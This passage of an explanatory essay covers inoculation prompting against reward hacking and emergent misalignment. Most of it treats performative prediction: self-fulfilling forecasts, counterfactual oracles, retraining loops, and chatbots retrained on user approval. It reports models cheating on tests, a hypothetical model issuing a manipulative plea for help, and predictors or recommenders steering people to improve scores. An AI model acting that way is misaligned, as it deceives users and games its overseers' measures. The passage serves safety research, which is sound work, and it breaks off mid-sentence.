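Developers can also leave the cheating in the log and change the prompts. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added explicit requests for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, such as an instruction to hard-code the solution. Models then learned less of that behaviour, plausibly because the request already makes the recorded cheating probable, so training does less to change how the model behaves when the request is absent. Azarbal and colleagues had instead removed a request that explained the reasoning in their data.

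This method has had mixed results elsewhere. When Khalifa and colleagues used it during reinforcement learning, cheating nearly disappeared once they removed the request, but the model solved fewer problems early in training. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports that simple prompts that work in toy experiments do not scale.

Good data can weaken the broader effects. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in datasets of 6,000 and saw misalignment only when 75 percent of the code was insecure, or 25 percent of the health advice was wrong. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5 percent, when their test questions showed no misalignment yet. They also took a model that insecure code had made broadly misaligned and retrained it on either secure code or good health advice, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, its misalignment score was 0.1 percent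 with secure code and 0.5 percent with health advice. But by the end of retraining, the model given health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code. The unrelated good data had suppressed most of the general misalignment but left more of the insecure coding that the model had learned to copy.

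## Predictions that influence their own outcome after deployment

A model that only predicts, trained on a log free of cheating, has no long-run reward to maximise and no cheating to copy. But once it is deployed, people read its predictions and act on them. Suppose a newspaper trains a predictor on decades of banking records and publishes its forecasts. When readers see a forecast that a bank is likely to suffer a run, they withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely.

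Let f(q) be the probability of a run if the newspaper announces the probability q. A forecast is *self-consistent*, or a *fixed point*, if

q = f(q),

so that it is still correct after readers have reacted to it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a bank-run example in which

f(q) = q − 1.5 (q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

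The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so any of these three forecasts would be correct if announced for the same bank on the same day. Announcing 10 percent keeps readers calm enough that the risk is 10 percent, and announcing 90 percent frightens them enough to make it 90 percent.

If readers react more mildly, say with f(q) = 0.1 + 0.5q, only 20 percent is self-consistent. There may also be no self-consistent forecast. Suppose the central bank guarantees all deposits whenever the forecast exceeds 50 percent, and the risk of a run is 5 percent with the guarantee and 80 percent without it. Any forecast up to 50 percent is then too low, and any higher one is too high. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe the same problem for Covid forecasts, where a forecast of many infections leads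 policy makers to impose the social distancing that prevents them. The problem arises only if f has a sudden jump, because a continuous f always has at least one self-consistent forecast.

The old banking records don't determine which forecast the predictor will give, because its forecasts never affected them. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, point out that several rules fit such a log equally well. The predictor might learn to forecast what would happen if nobody saw its answer, or what will happen once people do see it. Or it might expect people to see a forecast from some system, but not recognize that system as itself. These rules give the same forecasts on every training record and differ only after deployment.

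### What a score-seeking predictor would announce

The most worrying possibility is a predictor that takes its own influence into account and announces whatever will earn the best score. A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring forecasts under which forecasters do best by reporting their true beliefs, provided their reports don't affect the outcome. One example is the Brier score, which imposes a penalty of (q − y)², where y is 1 if the run happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

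(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)).

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second how unpredictable the outcome is. Without influence, the second term is constant and honesty is the best policy. With influence, a forecaster can also reduce the penalty by making the outcome more certain. In the bank-run example, the penalties are:

| Announced risk | Actual risk | Expected penalty |
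|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Announcing that a run is certain earns the best score. This overstates the risk by about five percentage points, but it also makes the run very likely, and the gain in predictability outweighs the error. With the milder readers, announcing no risk scores best. The actual risk is then 10 percent, and the penalty is 0.10, compared with 0.16 for the self-consistent forecast of 20 percent. That false forecast protects the bank only because survival is the easier outcome to bring about.

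Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in some cases like this, even when there is exactly one self-consistent forecast. They also show that when reactions vary smoothly and at random, a best-scoring forecast that avoids probabilities of 0 and 1 is almost never self-consistent. They simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes each, using a scoring rule equivalent to Brier's. The best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

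For yes-or-no questions, if we know a limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes, we can design a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to self-consistent as we like. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every rule with this guarantee, the stakes must vary enormously between probabilities. A human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and only a few cents near 1/2. Such a rule also favours either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast, so the forecaster still has a stake in what happens to the bank. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can remove the error, and the smallest achievable error grows with the forecaster's influence. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and finds a simple class of scoring rules that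 discourages manipulation in that model.

All these results assume a forecaster that weighs the effects of its announcements. Training on a fixed log doesn't reward this, but a model might still do it for some other reason.

### The 2019 debate about manipulative predictions

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a capable predictor might choose outputs partly for their effects, even if its training rewarded only correct predictions. He considered a model that learns by predicting hidden parts of documents, as language models do. To predict one word well, such a model often has to look further ahead. Whether "a" or "an" follows "I bought" depends on the word after that. A capable model might therefore compare whole stories about where a text is heading and choose the most coherent one. If it knows that its answer affects what it will read next, those stories would include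 that effect, which may then influence the answer it chooses.

Suppose engineers ask the model to name a promising material for solar cells, then give it journal articles about whichever material it names. Articles about pyrite tend to be confusing, while those about hematite are clear. The model might answer "hematite" because a clear article makes a more plausible story, even though pyrite was its better guess.

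A commenter replied that consistent probabilities would prevent this. Suppose a model gives "pyrite" a probability of 0.6 and "hematite" 0.4, and that 100 equally likely articles could follow "pyrite" but only two could follow "hematite". Each pyrite article has a probability of 0.6/100 = 0.006, and each hematite article 0.4/2 = 0.2. A program that searches for the single most probable article will choose hematite. But the pyrite articles add up to 0.6, so a model that samples from its probabilities will answer "pyrite" 60 percent of the time.

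Someone who thinks X likely and Y unlikely, and then learns that X causes Y, should usually raise their estimate of Y, but people sometimes lower their estimate of X instead. Byrnes accepted that this mistake is illogical but expected practical systems to make it sometimes too. A model that made it with its own answer as X would be choosing the answer for its consequences.

The commenter also argued that *gradient descent*, the usual training method, doesn't search for outputs that would make later text easier to predict. It repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error on recorded examples. If the model predicts that the EU will pass a law on potatoes, and the text turns out to be about corn, the update makes "corn" more likely. An odd message that got people to supply easier data would be a poor prediction of the next word, so training would make it less likely.

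Even if the model's outputs influenced its later training data, the commenter expected it to settle on the first self-consistent predictions it reached, not the most predictable ones. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, reach a similar conclusion about training that ignores a prediction's effect on the outcome. The self-consistent prediction that results depends on where training starts.

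Byrnes answered that manipulation could arise even if training doesn't reward it, as a side effect of habits that training does reward. Examples are looking for patterns everywhere, even in the model's own reasoning, and using any known cause-and-effect relationship to refine a guess. Each habit improves ordinary predictions, but together they could lead a model to work out what its answer will cause and let that affect the answer.

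The gradient descent argument confirms that training on a fixed log doesn't push a model towards manipulative answers, but it doesn't rule out a trained model giving them. Byrnes described one way this could happen without that pressure, but he didn't show that it happens in any real system, and he left it as an open experimental question for current language models. He was also unsure what goal such a model would be steering towards. Occasional reasoning errors that push in different directions would be much less dangerous than a consistent search for predictable outcomes.

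*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes using language models as predictors. It assumes that a pure predictor is *myopic*, meaning that it makes each output the best available prediction and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier.

### Effects that nobody planned

The engineers in the solar-cell example set up the feedback on purpose, but it can also arise by accident. Byrnes imagined a model that has to complete a sentence about a new EU law but instead outputs a plea for help, claiming that it is trapped in a computer chip and will suffer unless someone feeds it zeros. If a staff member is watching and complies, a long run of zeros follows, which is very easy to predict. Engineers also create this kind of feedback when they filter a log after seeing a trial version's results.

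A fixed log largely keeps a model from learning about such effects by experience, provided its parameters also stay frozen while people question it.

It is harder to prevent a model from inferring the effects of its outputs. Text about AI describes how engineers monitor training and how users act on a chatbot's answers. A model that has learned this and recognises that it is such a system could conclude that people will react to its outputs, even if it has never seen an example of them doing so. A fixed log doesn't block this inference, and Byrnes saw no practical way to block it in a model with broad knowledge of the world.

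### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

A predictor can also learn from fresh data without influencing them, if its developers score only the answers that nobody has read. This is the idea behind the *counterfactual oracle*, which Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed for a system so intelligent that it could talk its users into anything. Each question goes through four steps:

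1. People ask about a quantity F that they can measure later, such as a company's profit, and the oracle produces an answer o.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer, which happens with a small probability. This is an *erasure*.
3. After an erasure, nobody reads the answer. An automated system waits until F is known and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule S(F, o).
4. Without an erasure, the oracle's episode ends with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

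The reward is therefore I · S(F, o), where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle maximises it by answering

o = E[F | erasure],

the value to expect if nobody sees the answer. An unread answer can't affect F, so the scoring rule rewards honesty again. Persuading the users of something earns nothing, because the reward is already fixed at zero when they read the answer. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, adds that the design also works for a plain sequence predictor that has no reward function.

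Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains that this has two advantages over training on a log of old records. The oracle keeps learning as the world changes, and its training questions don't differ systematically from the questions whose answers people will read, because the random draw comes after the answer.

The main drawback is lower accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company earned a fixed base profit b if nobody read the forecast, and 0.7b plus 0.6 times the forecast if people did. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on those that people read. For a company with a base profit of 6, the network forecast 6, and when people read that forecast the company earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The self-consistent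 forecast would have been 10.5, but the training did not reward the network for giving it.

Erasures also yield little training data and make more work for users. If the system hides one answer in 100, the oracle learns from only that one, and the users must still carry out whatever the question was about without seeing the answer. To train an oracle on whether a medical treatment works, for example, someone has to test the treatment after an erasure without having seen the oracle's advice.

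Users also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first would then be predicting a world influenced by the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes extend this problem to rival companies. Suppose two AI companies each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices as if nobody will read its own forecast, but accounts for people reading the other's. The two forecasts are in equilibrium only if they are self-consistent, so the fixed points that the design was meant to avoid return.

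When people want a warning, a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it may be exactly what they need. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that users who ask about future risks want to make the predictions false by acting on them. A central bank deciding whether to guarantee deposits wants to know that the risk is 80 percent if it does nothing. The same work proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the oracle plans with. This avoids losing real answers, but the oracle must then rely on its model to predict what happens when nobody reads them.

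Dai also objects to calling the design safe without qualification. In every training episode where tampering doesn't occur, a model that tries to match the true outcome behaves the same as one that would tamper with the scoring system if it could. In the discussion of Dai's post, Paul Christiano replied that gradient descent wouldn't optimise for tampering. That seems right, but as with a fixed log, what the trained model does can still differ from what training rewards.

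### Choosing among self-consistent answers

Bengio and colleagues want published forecasts to remain accurate after people have read them. Their predictor therefore estimates the risk of a run separately for each possible announcement q, written

Q(run | do(announce q)).

The "do" means that the predictor treats q as set from outside. Newspapers usually announce a 90 percent risk when a bank is already in trouble, so in an ordinary conditional probability, the announcement would count as evidence of past trouble. With "do", the announcement can change only the predictor's estimates of what happens afterwards.

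The predictor only supplies estimates, and a separate program then looks for values of q that equal the predictor's estimate when q is announced. In the bank-run example, the program would find 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and choose among them using explicit criteria that people can audit. If the criterion were to choose the least harmful outcome, it would announce 0.1.

Rubi and Johannes had earlier objected to having an oracle choose the self-consistent answer that is best for humanity, because this requires giving a machine the right values, a problem oracles were supposed to avoid. Bengio and colleagues' design moves the problem into a program that auditors can read. This is an improvement over an unexplained preference inside a neural network, but whoever writes the rule still strongly influences whether the bank survives.

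The program also needs good estimates for announcements that nobody has made. Old records show how people reacted to other forecasters, whom they may have trusted more or less than they would trust the newspaper's system. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset.

If no self-consistent forecast exists, the program can announce the q closest to the resulting risk. In the deposit guarantee example, that forecast is 50 percent. The central bank then does nothing, and the actual risk is 80 percent. A forecast that wrong could do more harm than withholding an answer, which the design also allows.

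Boeken and colleagues offer a better solution for such cases, which is to forecast the outcome separately for each possible response. The newspaper would report a risk of 5 percent if the central bank guarantees deposits and 80 percent if it doesn't. Both numbers stay correct whatever the central bank decides, as long as the forecast affects the run only through that decision. If the forecast also frightens depositors directly, the correct numbers again depend on what the newspaper reports.

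Scoring these conditional forecasts creates another opportunity for manipulation, because only one of the responses happens. Suppose a guarantee would reduce the risk of a run from 95 to 40 percent. An honest forecaster reports both numbers, the central bank issues the guarantee, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A dishonest forecaster says a run is certain with the guarantee and 95 percent likely without it. The central bank does nothing, the expected penalty falls to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and nobody can check the false claim. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail to elicit correct forecasts even when each conditional probability is independent of the announcement.

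They propose two remedies. One ties the forecaster's score to how well things turn out for the decision-maker. This removes the conflict but gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, which Bengio and colleagues want to avoid. The other scores the forecaster on an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the true probabilities, so it gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable. For a yes-or-no event, one such estimate is the product of the errors on two independent outcomes that follow the same announcement, (q − y₁)(q − y₂), which averages (q − f(q))². This is feasible for thousands of similar loans, but not for a possible run on a single bank, where there aren't two independent outcomes to observe.

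Training on old banking records gives a predictor no opportunity to gain by misleading the central bank. It would have that opportunity if it were scored or retrained on decisions that its own forecasts had influenced.

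## What repeated retraining does when predictions change the data

Developers routinely retrain models on new records. Suppose a bank forecasts how likely loan applicants are to default, and charges more interest when the forecast is higher. The extra interest makes the loans harder to repay, so higher forecasts cause more defaults. The bank records these defaults and fits next year's model to them. Each log is fixed during training, but it contains the effects of the previous model.

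To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose all applicants look alike, so the model is a single number t, the forecast probability of default. Using the forecast makes the actual probability 0.2 + 0.4t. The loss is the squared error, as in the Brier score, so the forecast that best fits a log is the share of its borrowers who defaulted. If the bank starts with a forecast of 0, retraining proceeds like this:

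| Year | Forecast in use | Share who default | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.208 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.312 | 0.216 |
| 4 | 0.312 | 0.325 | 0.219 |
| Eventually | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.222 |

The forecast t settles at 1/3, the solution of t = 0.2 + 0.4t, and is then accurate. As it settles, the default rate rises from 20 to 33 percent.

### Stable points and optimal points

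Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction*. A 2023 survey with the same title, by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts invalidate themselves by changing the economy.

The theory's central device is the *distribution map* D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. For the bank, D(t) is a default with probability 0.2 + 0.4t. Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the expected loss of model θ on the data that model φ produces. The *performative risk* of a model is its expected loss on the data that it produces itself:

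PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

Retraining, or *repeated risk minimisation*, fits each model to the data from the last one:

θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₖ)).

A *performatively stable point* θ_S is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S)). A *performatively optimal point* θ_O minimises PR(θ), in which θ determines both the predictions and the data.

For the bank, the stable point is 1/3. To find the optimal point, let p = 0.2 + 0.4t. The expected loss is then

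(t − p)² + p(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.2t²,

which is lowest at t = 0. That forecast is false, since 20 percent of borrowers still default, but it makes defaults rarer and so easier to predict.

A model can reduce performative risk by fitting the current data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *learning*, or by changing the data to make them easier to fit, which they call *steering*. If the bank moves from its stable forecast of 1/3 to a forecast of 0, its loss on the existing data rises by 0.111, from 0.222 to 0.333. But once the bank uses the new forecast, fewer borrowers default, and the loss falls by 0.133 to 0.2, so the gain from steering is slightly larger than the loss of accuracy.

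Here steering would happen to help the borrowers. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, steering exaggerates the difference between two groups. With suitable numbers, one group has a 70 percent chance of some outcome and the other has a 30 percent chance when the forecast for both is 50 percent. Forecasts above 50 percent raise the chance, and forecasts below 50 percent lower it. Retraining settles at accurate forecasts of 75 and 25 percent. The performatively optimal forecasts are 83 and 17 percent, which push the actual chances to about 77 and 23 percent.

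### Drift without a reward for it

The bank's expected loss rises every year, even though each new model fits its log as well as possible. If training had rewarded the model for its effect on borrowers, the forecast would have stayed at 0. Retraining moves the forecast away from 0 because no candidate forecast can change the defaults already in the log.

At the stable point, the slope of the loss on the fixed log is zero, so training leaves the forecast unchanged. The slope of the performative risk at that point is 0.4t, or about 0.13, so a program that minimised performative risk would lower the forecast. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the incentive to steer borrowers is present but hidden. Plain retraining therefore changes the world without being rewarded for it. The direction of the drift depends on how people react to the forecasts, regardless of which reactions would improve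 the score.

Some researchers have tried to remove this limitation. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can have much higher performative risk than optimal ones, and develop algorithms that minimise the risk directly. Developers can observe D(θ) only after deploying θ, so one family of methods deploys slightly different models, measures their losses, and adjusts θ in the direction that reduces the loss.

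Such methods reward steering as well as accuracy, so they use the kind of signal that Bengio and colleagues forbid. Developers can also introduce this signal unintentionally by keeping whichever deployed version had the lowest loss.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under three conditions:

- The loss is *γ-strongly convex* in the parameters, meaning that it curves upwards at least as steeply as a quadratic with second derivative γ.
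- The loss is *β-jointly smooth*, meaning that its gradient with respect to the parameters changes by at most β times any change in the parameters or in the data.
- The distribution map is *ε-sensitive*, meaning that changing the parameters by some distance moves the data distribution by at most ε times that distance. The theorem measures the movement by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance one has to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.

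Sensitivity limits how much a change of model alters the data, and the other two conditions limit how far the altered data can move the best fit. Together, they imply that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, and retraining converges to a unique stable point:

‖θₖ − θ_S‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ ‖θ₀ − θ_S‖.

For the bank's squared error, γ and β are both 2. Changing the forecast by some amount changes the default probability by 0.4 times as much, so ε is 0.4 and the factor is also 0.4. The forecasts in the table are 0.333, 0.133, 0.053 and 0.021 away from 1/3, and each distance is about 0.4 times the previous one.

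A further theorem limits how far apart stable and optimal points can be. Suppose changing a data point by some distance changes the loss by at most L times that distance, and let d be the distance between θ_S and θ_O. On the stable model's data, strong convexity makes the optimal model's loss higher by at least (γ/2)d². The optimal model has to recover this by steering, which can reduce its loss by at most Lεd. So (γ/2)d² ≤ Lεd, and therefore

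‖θ_O − θ_S‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

For the bank, L is 1 and the bound is 0.4, while the actual distance is 1/3. That is a large difference in a default forecast, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the two points are close in any practical sense.

If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road in proportion to t, the forecast risk of a jam, so that the actual risk is 1 − t. The sensitivity is 1, exactly at the limit. A forecast of 0 leads to a certain jam, so the next forecast is 1. The road then stays empty, so the forecast returns to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. A forecast of 1/2 is stable, but retraining reaches it only if it starts there.

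Retraining has no stable point when a sudden jump in people's reactions leaves no self-consistent forecast. In the deposit guarantee example, retrained forecasts would alternate between 80 and 5 percent. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice, because decision-makers often act when a prediction crosses a threshold.

Strong reactions can also create several stable points. In the bank-run example with self-consistent forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent, the reaction is too strong around 60 percent for the theorem to apply. If a newspaper retrained its forecasts on many such banks, a forecast that started at 50 percent would drift down to 10, while one that started at 70 would drift up to 90. An arbitrary difference in the first model would therefore determine whether most of the banks survived.

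The conditions describe a worst case, and retraining can work when they aren't met. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who changed details such as their number of open credit lines to get better scores. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the applicants changed little, and oscillated when they changed a lot. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) adapted this simulation in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* and found that the model often became accurate well before it stopped changing. But a neural network's loss is generally not strongly convex in its parameters, so this form of the theorem doesn't cover most modern systems.

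Better algorithms can't always find a stable point either. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable point is, in the worst case, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which researchers know no efficient method. This holds even for squared error and data that shift linearly with the parameters. Developers can bring the ratio below 1 by penalizing large parameters, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

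Another way to reach stability is to deploy a random mixture of models. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the pooled data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows that the minimax theorem of game theory implies that stable mixtures exist, and that ordinary online learning algorithms can find them no matter how sensitive the data are to the predictions.

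However, stability in this sense guarantees little about the accuracy of any one forecast. In the deposit example, the newspaper could announce 50 percent three times in five and slightly more than 50 percent otherwise. The central bank would step in only when the forecast exceeded 50 percent, so the risk would be 80 percent after the lower forecast and 5 percent after the higher one. The average risk would be exactly 50 percent, so no fixed forecast would fit the pooled log better than 50 percent, even though every individual forecast would be badly wrong.

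### Accurate forecasts that do harm

At its stable point, the bank's forecast is correct and a third of its borrowers default. Only a fifth of them would have defaulted if the bank had not charged them for the risk. The training loss doesn't count the harm from these extra defaults, because it measures only the gap between forecasts and outcomes.

The bank's own checks would not reveal the problem. To test for stability, its analysts would fit the best model to current data and see whether it beats the one in use. At a stable point it doesn't, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. The log doesn't record what the same borrowers would have done at lower interest rates, so the analysts can't use it to show that another model would have led to fewer defaults.

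*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can pass an accuracy audit while actively shaping the data. It constructs predictors that do this, and no efficient test in the class it considers can distinguish their predictions from the true outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of feedback loops, adds that the effects of these loops may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

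A more optimistic result comes from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. Suppose a video platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video, and promotes those with high predictions. The actual watch time is

s + b · (predicted watch time),

where s is the *stable signal*, the part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's quality, and b is the strength of the model's influence. The bank's example has the same form, with s = 0.2 and b = 0.4. If b is 2 and s is 1 minute, plain retraining from 0 gives predictions of 1, 3, 7 and 15 minutes, and they keep growing. Adding a penalty of δ times the squared prediction changes the update to

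next prediction = (s + b · current prediction) / (1 + δ).

For positive b, this converges to s/(1 + δ − b) whenever δ > b − 1. The predictions are then too low, but if b is the same for every video, they are all proportional to s, so the platform ends up ranking videos by quality however strong its influence is.

The result changes if some videos respond more to promotion than others. Hardt shows that, without a penalty, the stable prediction for each video is then s/(1 − b), so the predictions may not rank the videos by quality. Suppose a documentary has s = 10 minutes and b = 0.5, while a celebrity clip has s = 6 and b = 0.8. Retraining settles at 20 minutes for the documentary and 30 for the clip, so the platform ranks the clip higher, even though nothing rewarded the model for finding content it could influence. With a penalty of δ = 1, the predictions would be 6.7 and 5 minutes, which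 restores the order of quality in this case.

Developers can use two rounds of retraining to measure a model's influence. At the bank, the forecast rose by 0.2 and then by 0.08, so the ratio of the changes is b = 0.4. Developers could then calculate the stable forecast directly as 0.2/(1 − 0.4) = 1/3. They could use the same information to calculate the best steering forecast. The measurement is reliable only if people's reactions stay the same between rounds. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies the more realistic case in which the distribution map changes over time.

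### Populations that remember

In the basic theory, borrowers respond only to the current forecast. But someone who defaulted last year may still be in debt this year, whatever the bank now predicts. Brown and colleagues therefore let the new distribution depend on the previous one as well:

dₖ = Tr(dₖ₋₁; θₖ),

where Tr is the *transition map*. Retraining is at rest only at a *stable pair*, where the model is the best fit to the distribution and deploying the model again leaves the distribution unchanged.

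Suppose hardship persists, so that the default rate is 0.2 + 0.4t + 0.3 times last year's rate. With repeated retraining, the rate now settles at 2/3, twice the earlier figure. If the bank kept its forecast at 0, the rate would settle at about 0.29. Persistent hardship raises the rate a little by itself, but much more when combined with retraining, because each year's defaults raise both the next forecast and the next year's hardship.

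Memory also makes convergence harder to guarantee. Brown and colleagues require ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε now limits how strongly the data respond to changes in both the model and the previous distribution. For squared error, this means ε < 1/2 instead of ε < 1. The stricter limit is necessary in their example, where the outcome is 1 + ε · (last outcome) + ε · (forecast). Each round of retraining multiplies the previous change in the forecast by 2ε, so the forecasts grow without limit when ε is above 1/2.

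One remedy is to retrain only after the population has adjusted to the current model. This can require fewer training runs, but in Brown and colleagues' simulation it took longer overall to settle.

When the population has memory, the performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest loss after the population has fully adjusted to it. A method that seeks this model would therefore reward changing people slowly in ways that reduce the loss only after many rounds. Brown and colleagues point out that plain retraining only exploits the data it has and never explores.

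### Policies that change their environment

Perdomo and colleagues note that retraining resembles offline reinforcement learning. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) develops this connection with a model in which deploying a policy π changes both the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. Let V(π′; π) be the long-run reward that policy π′ would earn in the environment that π produces. A policy π is stable if π′ = π maximises V(π′; π) with the environment held fixed, and optimal if it maximises V(π; π). Each round of retraining is offline reinforcement learning on data collected by the last deployed policy.

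Here retraining leaves out much less of the learner's influence than it does in prediction. When the recommender from the earlier example hooks a calm reader, it changes the reader's state under the environment's existing rules. Every round of retraining rewards that change, so a stable policy can be highly manipulative. Retraining leaves out only the policy's effect on the rules themselves, such as the way a year of clickbait could make calm readers easier to hook.

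Mandal and colleagues give an example with one situation and two actions, a and b. If the policy chooses a with probability q, then a earns a reward of 0.5 − εq and b earns 0.5 + εq. For example, a could be a serious article and b a light one, with readers enjoying light articles more after some serious ones. The stable policy always chooses b and earns 0.5 per step. With ε = 0.2, choosing a a quarter of the time would earn 0.525, but retraining never produces this policy because b's reward is at least as high as a's in every log.

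Mandal and colleagues prove convergence by adding a penalty that spreads the policy's choices more evenly over situations and actions. The weight of the penalty must exceed

12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5S ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of situations, γ is now the discount factor, and ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and the transitions. Even with two situations, a discount of 0.9 and sensitivities of only 0.01, the weight must be about 41,000. If each reward is at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so a penalty of that size would swamp it. Smaller penalties may work in practice, but the theorem says little about a recommender whose developers want it to earn a high reward.

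Random mixtures help less in reinforcement learning than in prediction. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that an algorithm can always find a mixture that is *locally* stable, meaning roughly that no small change to the policies would increase their reward in the environments they produce. But it also gives an example of an environment where no mixture is *globally* stable, because some quite different policy would do substantially better. Near-global stability becomes possible if there is a limit on how much the deployed policy can alter the transitions.

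*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier work for settling for stable policies with lower rewards, and instead seeks the policy that earns the most after the environment has responded to it. A recommender trained this way would be rewarded both for hooking readers and for making them easier to hook.

### Language models trained on text they influenced

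Language models enter the same loop when developers train new versions on text that older versions wrote. Hardt models this as a mixture. If a share λ of the new training text comes from the current model Pₖ and the rest follows a stable human distribution P*, the next model is

Pₖ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P* + λPₖ,

so each round multiplies the difference from human text by λ. Suppose people use a word in one sentence per thousand and the model uses it in five. With 90 percent generated text, the gap of four falls to 3.6 after one round and to about 0.4 after 22. A small but steady supply of human text is therefore enough to correct the model.

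Correction is much slower if developers keep all the old data. If they add the same mixture to a growing pool each round and train on the whole pool, the gap shrinks in proportion to k^(−0.1), where k is the number of rounds. Halving the gap therefore takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

These results assume unlimited data and a model that fits the data perfectly. With finite samples, a rare phrase can be missing from one round's text and disappear from the next model. This is one cause of *model collapse*, in which models trained on generated text lose parts of the original distribution. Hardt's formula doesn't account for such losses, but he cites other work in which fresh or accumulated human data stabilised training.

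The formula also assumes that human writing stays the same. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) collects evidence that it doesn't. One analysis implies that authors used a language model to process at least 13.5 percent of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. Another estimates that the share of model-modified content in computer science papers had reached 22 percent by September 2024. The vocabulary of unscripted podcasts has also become more like that of the models.

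If a fifth of the supposedly human text came from the current model, the example's gap would shrink by 8 percent per round instead of 10, a modest delay. A permanent change in how people write would matter more. If people permanently adopt the models' habits, P* itself moves. Later models would fit human text accurately, and comparing the two would no longer show that earlier models had changed how people write. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* links the models' overuse of certain words to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's reactions to a model's answers determine its reward.

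## How retraining on user feedback rewards manipulation

Suppose the newspaper adds a chatbot to its website and lets readers give each answer a thumbs-up. Once a month, engineers take a fixed log of recent conversations, keep the answers readers liked, and fine-tune the chatbot to imitate them.

Retraining on user feedback rewards answers for their effects on people, whereas the bank's retraining never rewarded a forecast for its effect on borrowers. The log stores each answer with the reaction it caused, and training favours the answers that got good reactions. If an answer got a thumbs-up by manipulating a reader, the next version will give that answer more often.

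### Online learning with a delay

Let pₖ(y) be the probability that version k of the chatbot gives answer y to some question, and let a(y) be the answer's approval rate, the share of readers who like it. Among the liked answers in the log, y then appears in proportion to pₖ(y) · a(y). A new version that fits those answers perfectly has

pₖ₊₁(y) = pₖ(y) · a(y) / Aₖ,

where Aₖ = Σ pₖ(y) · a(y) is the average approval rate of version k. Every answer that readers like more than average becomes more common, and every other answer becomes rarer or stays the same.

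An online reinforcement learner would instead raise the average approval rate directly, by following its slope:

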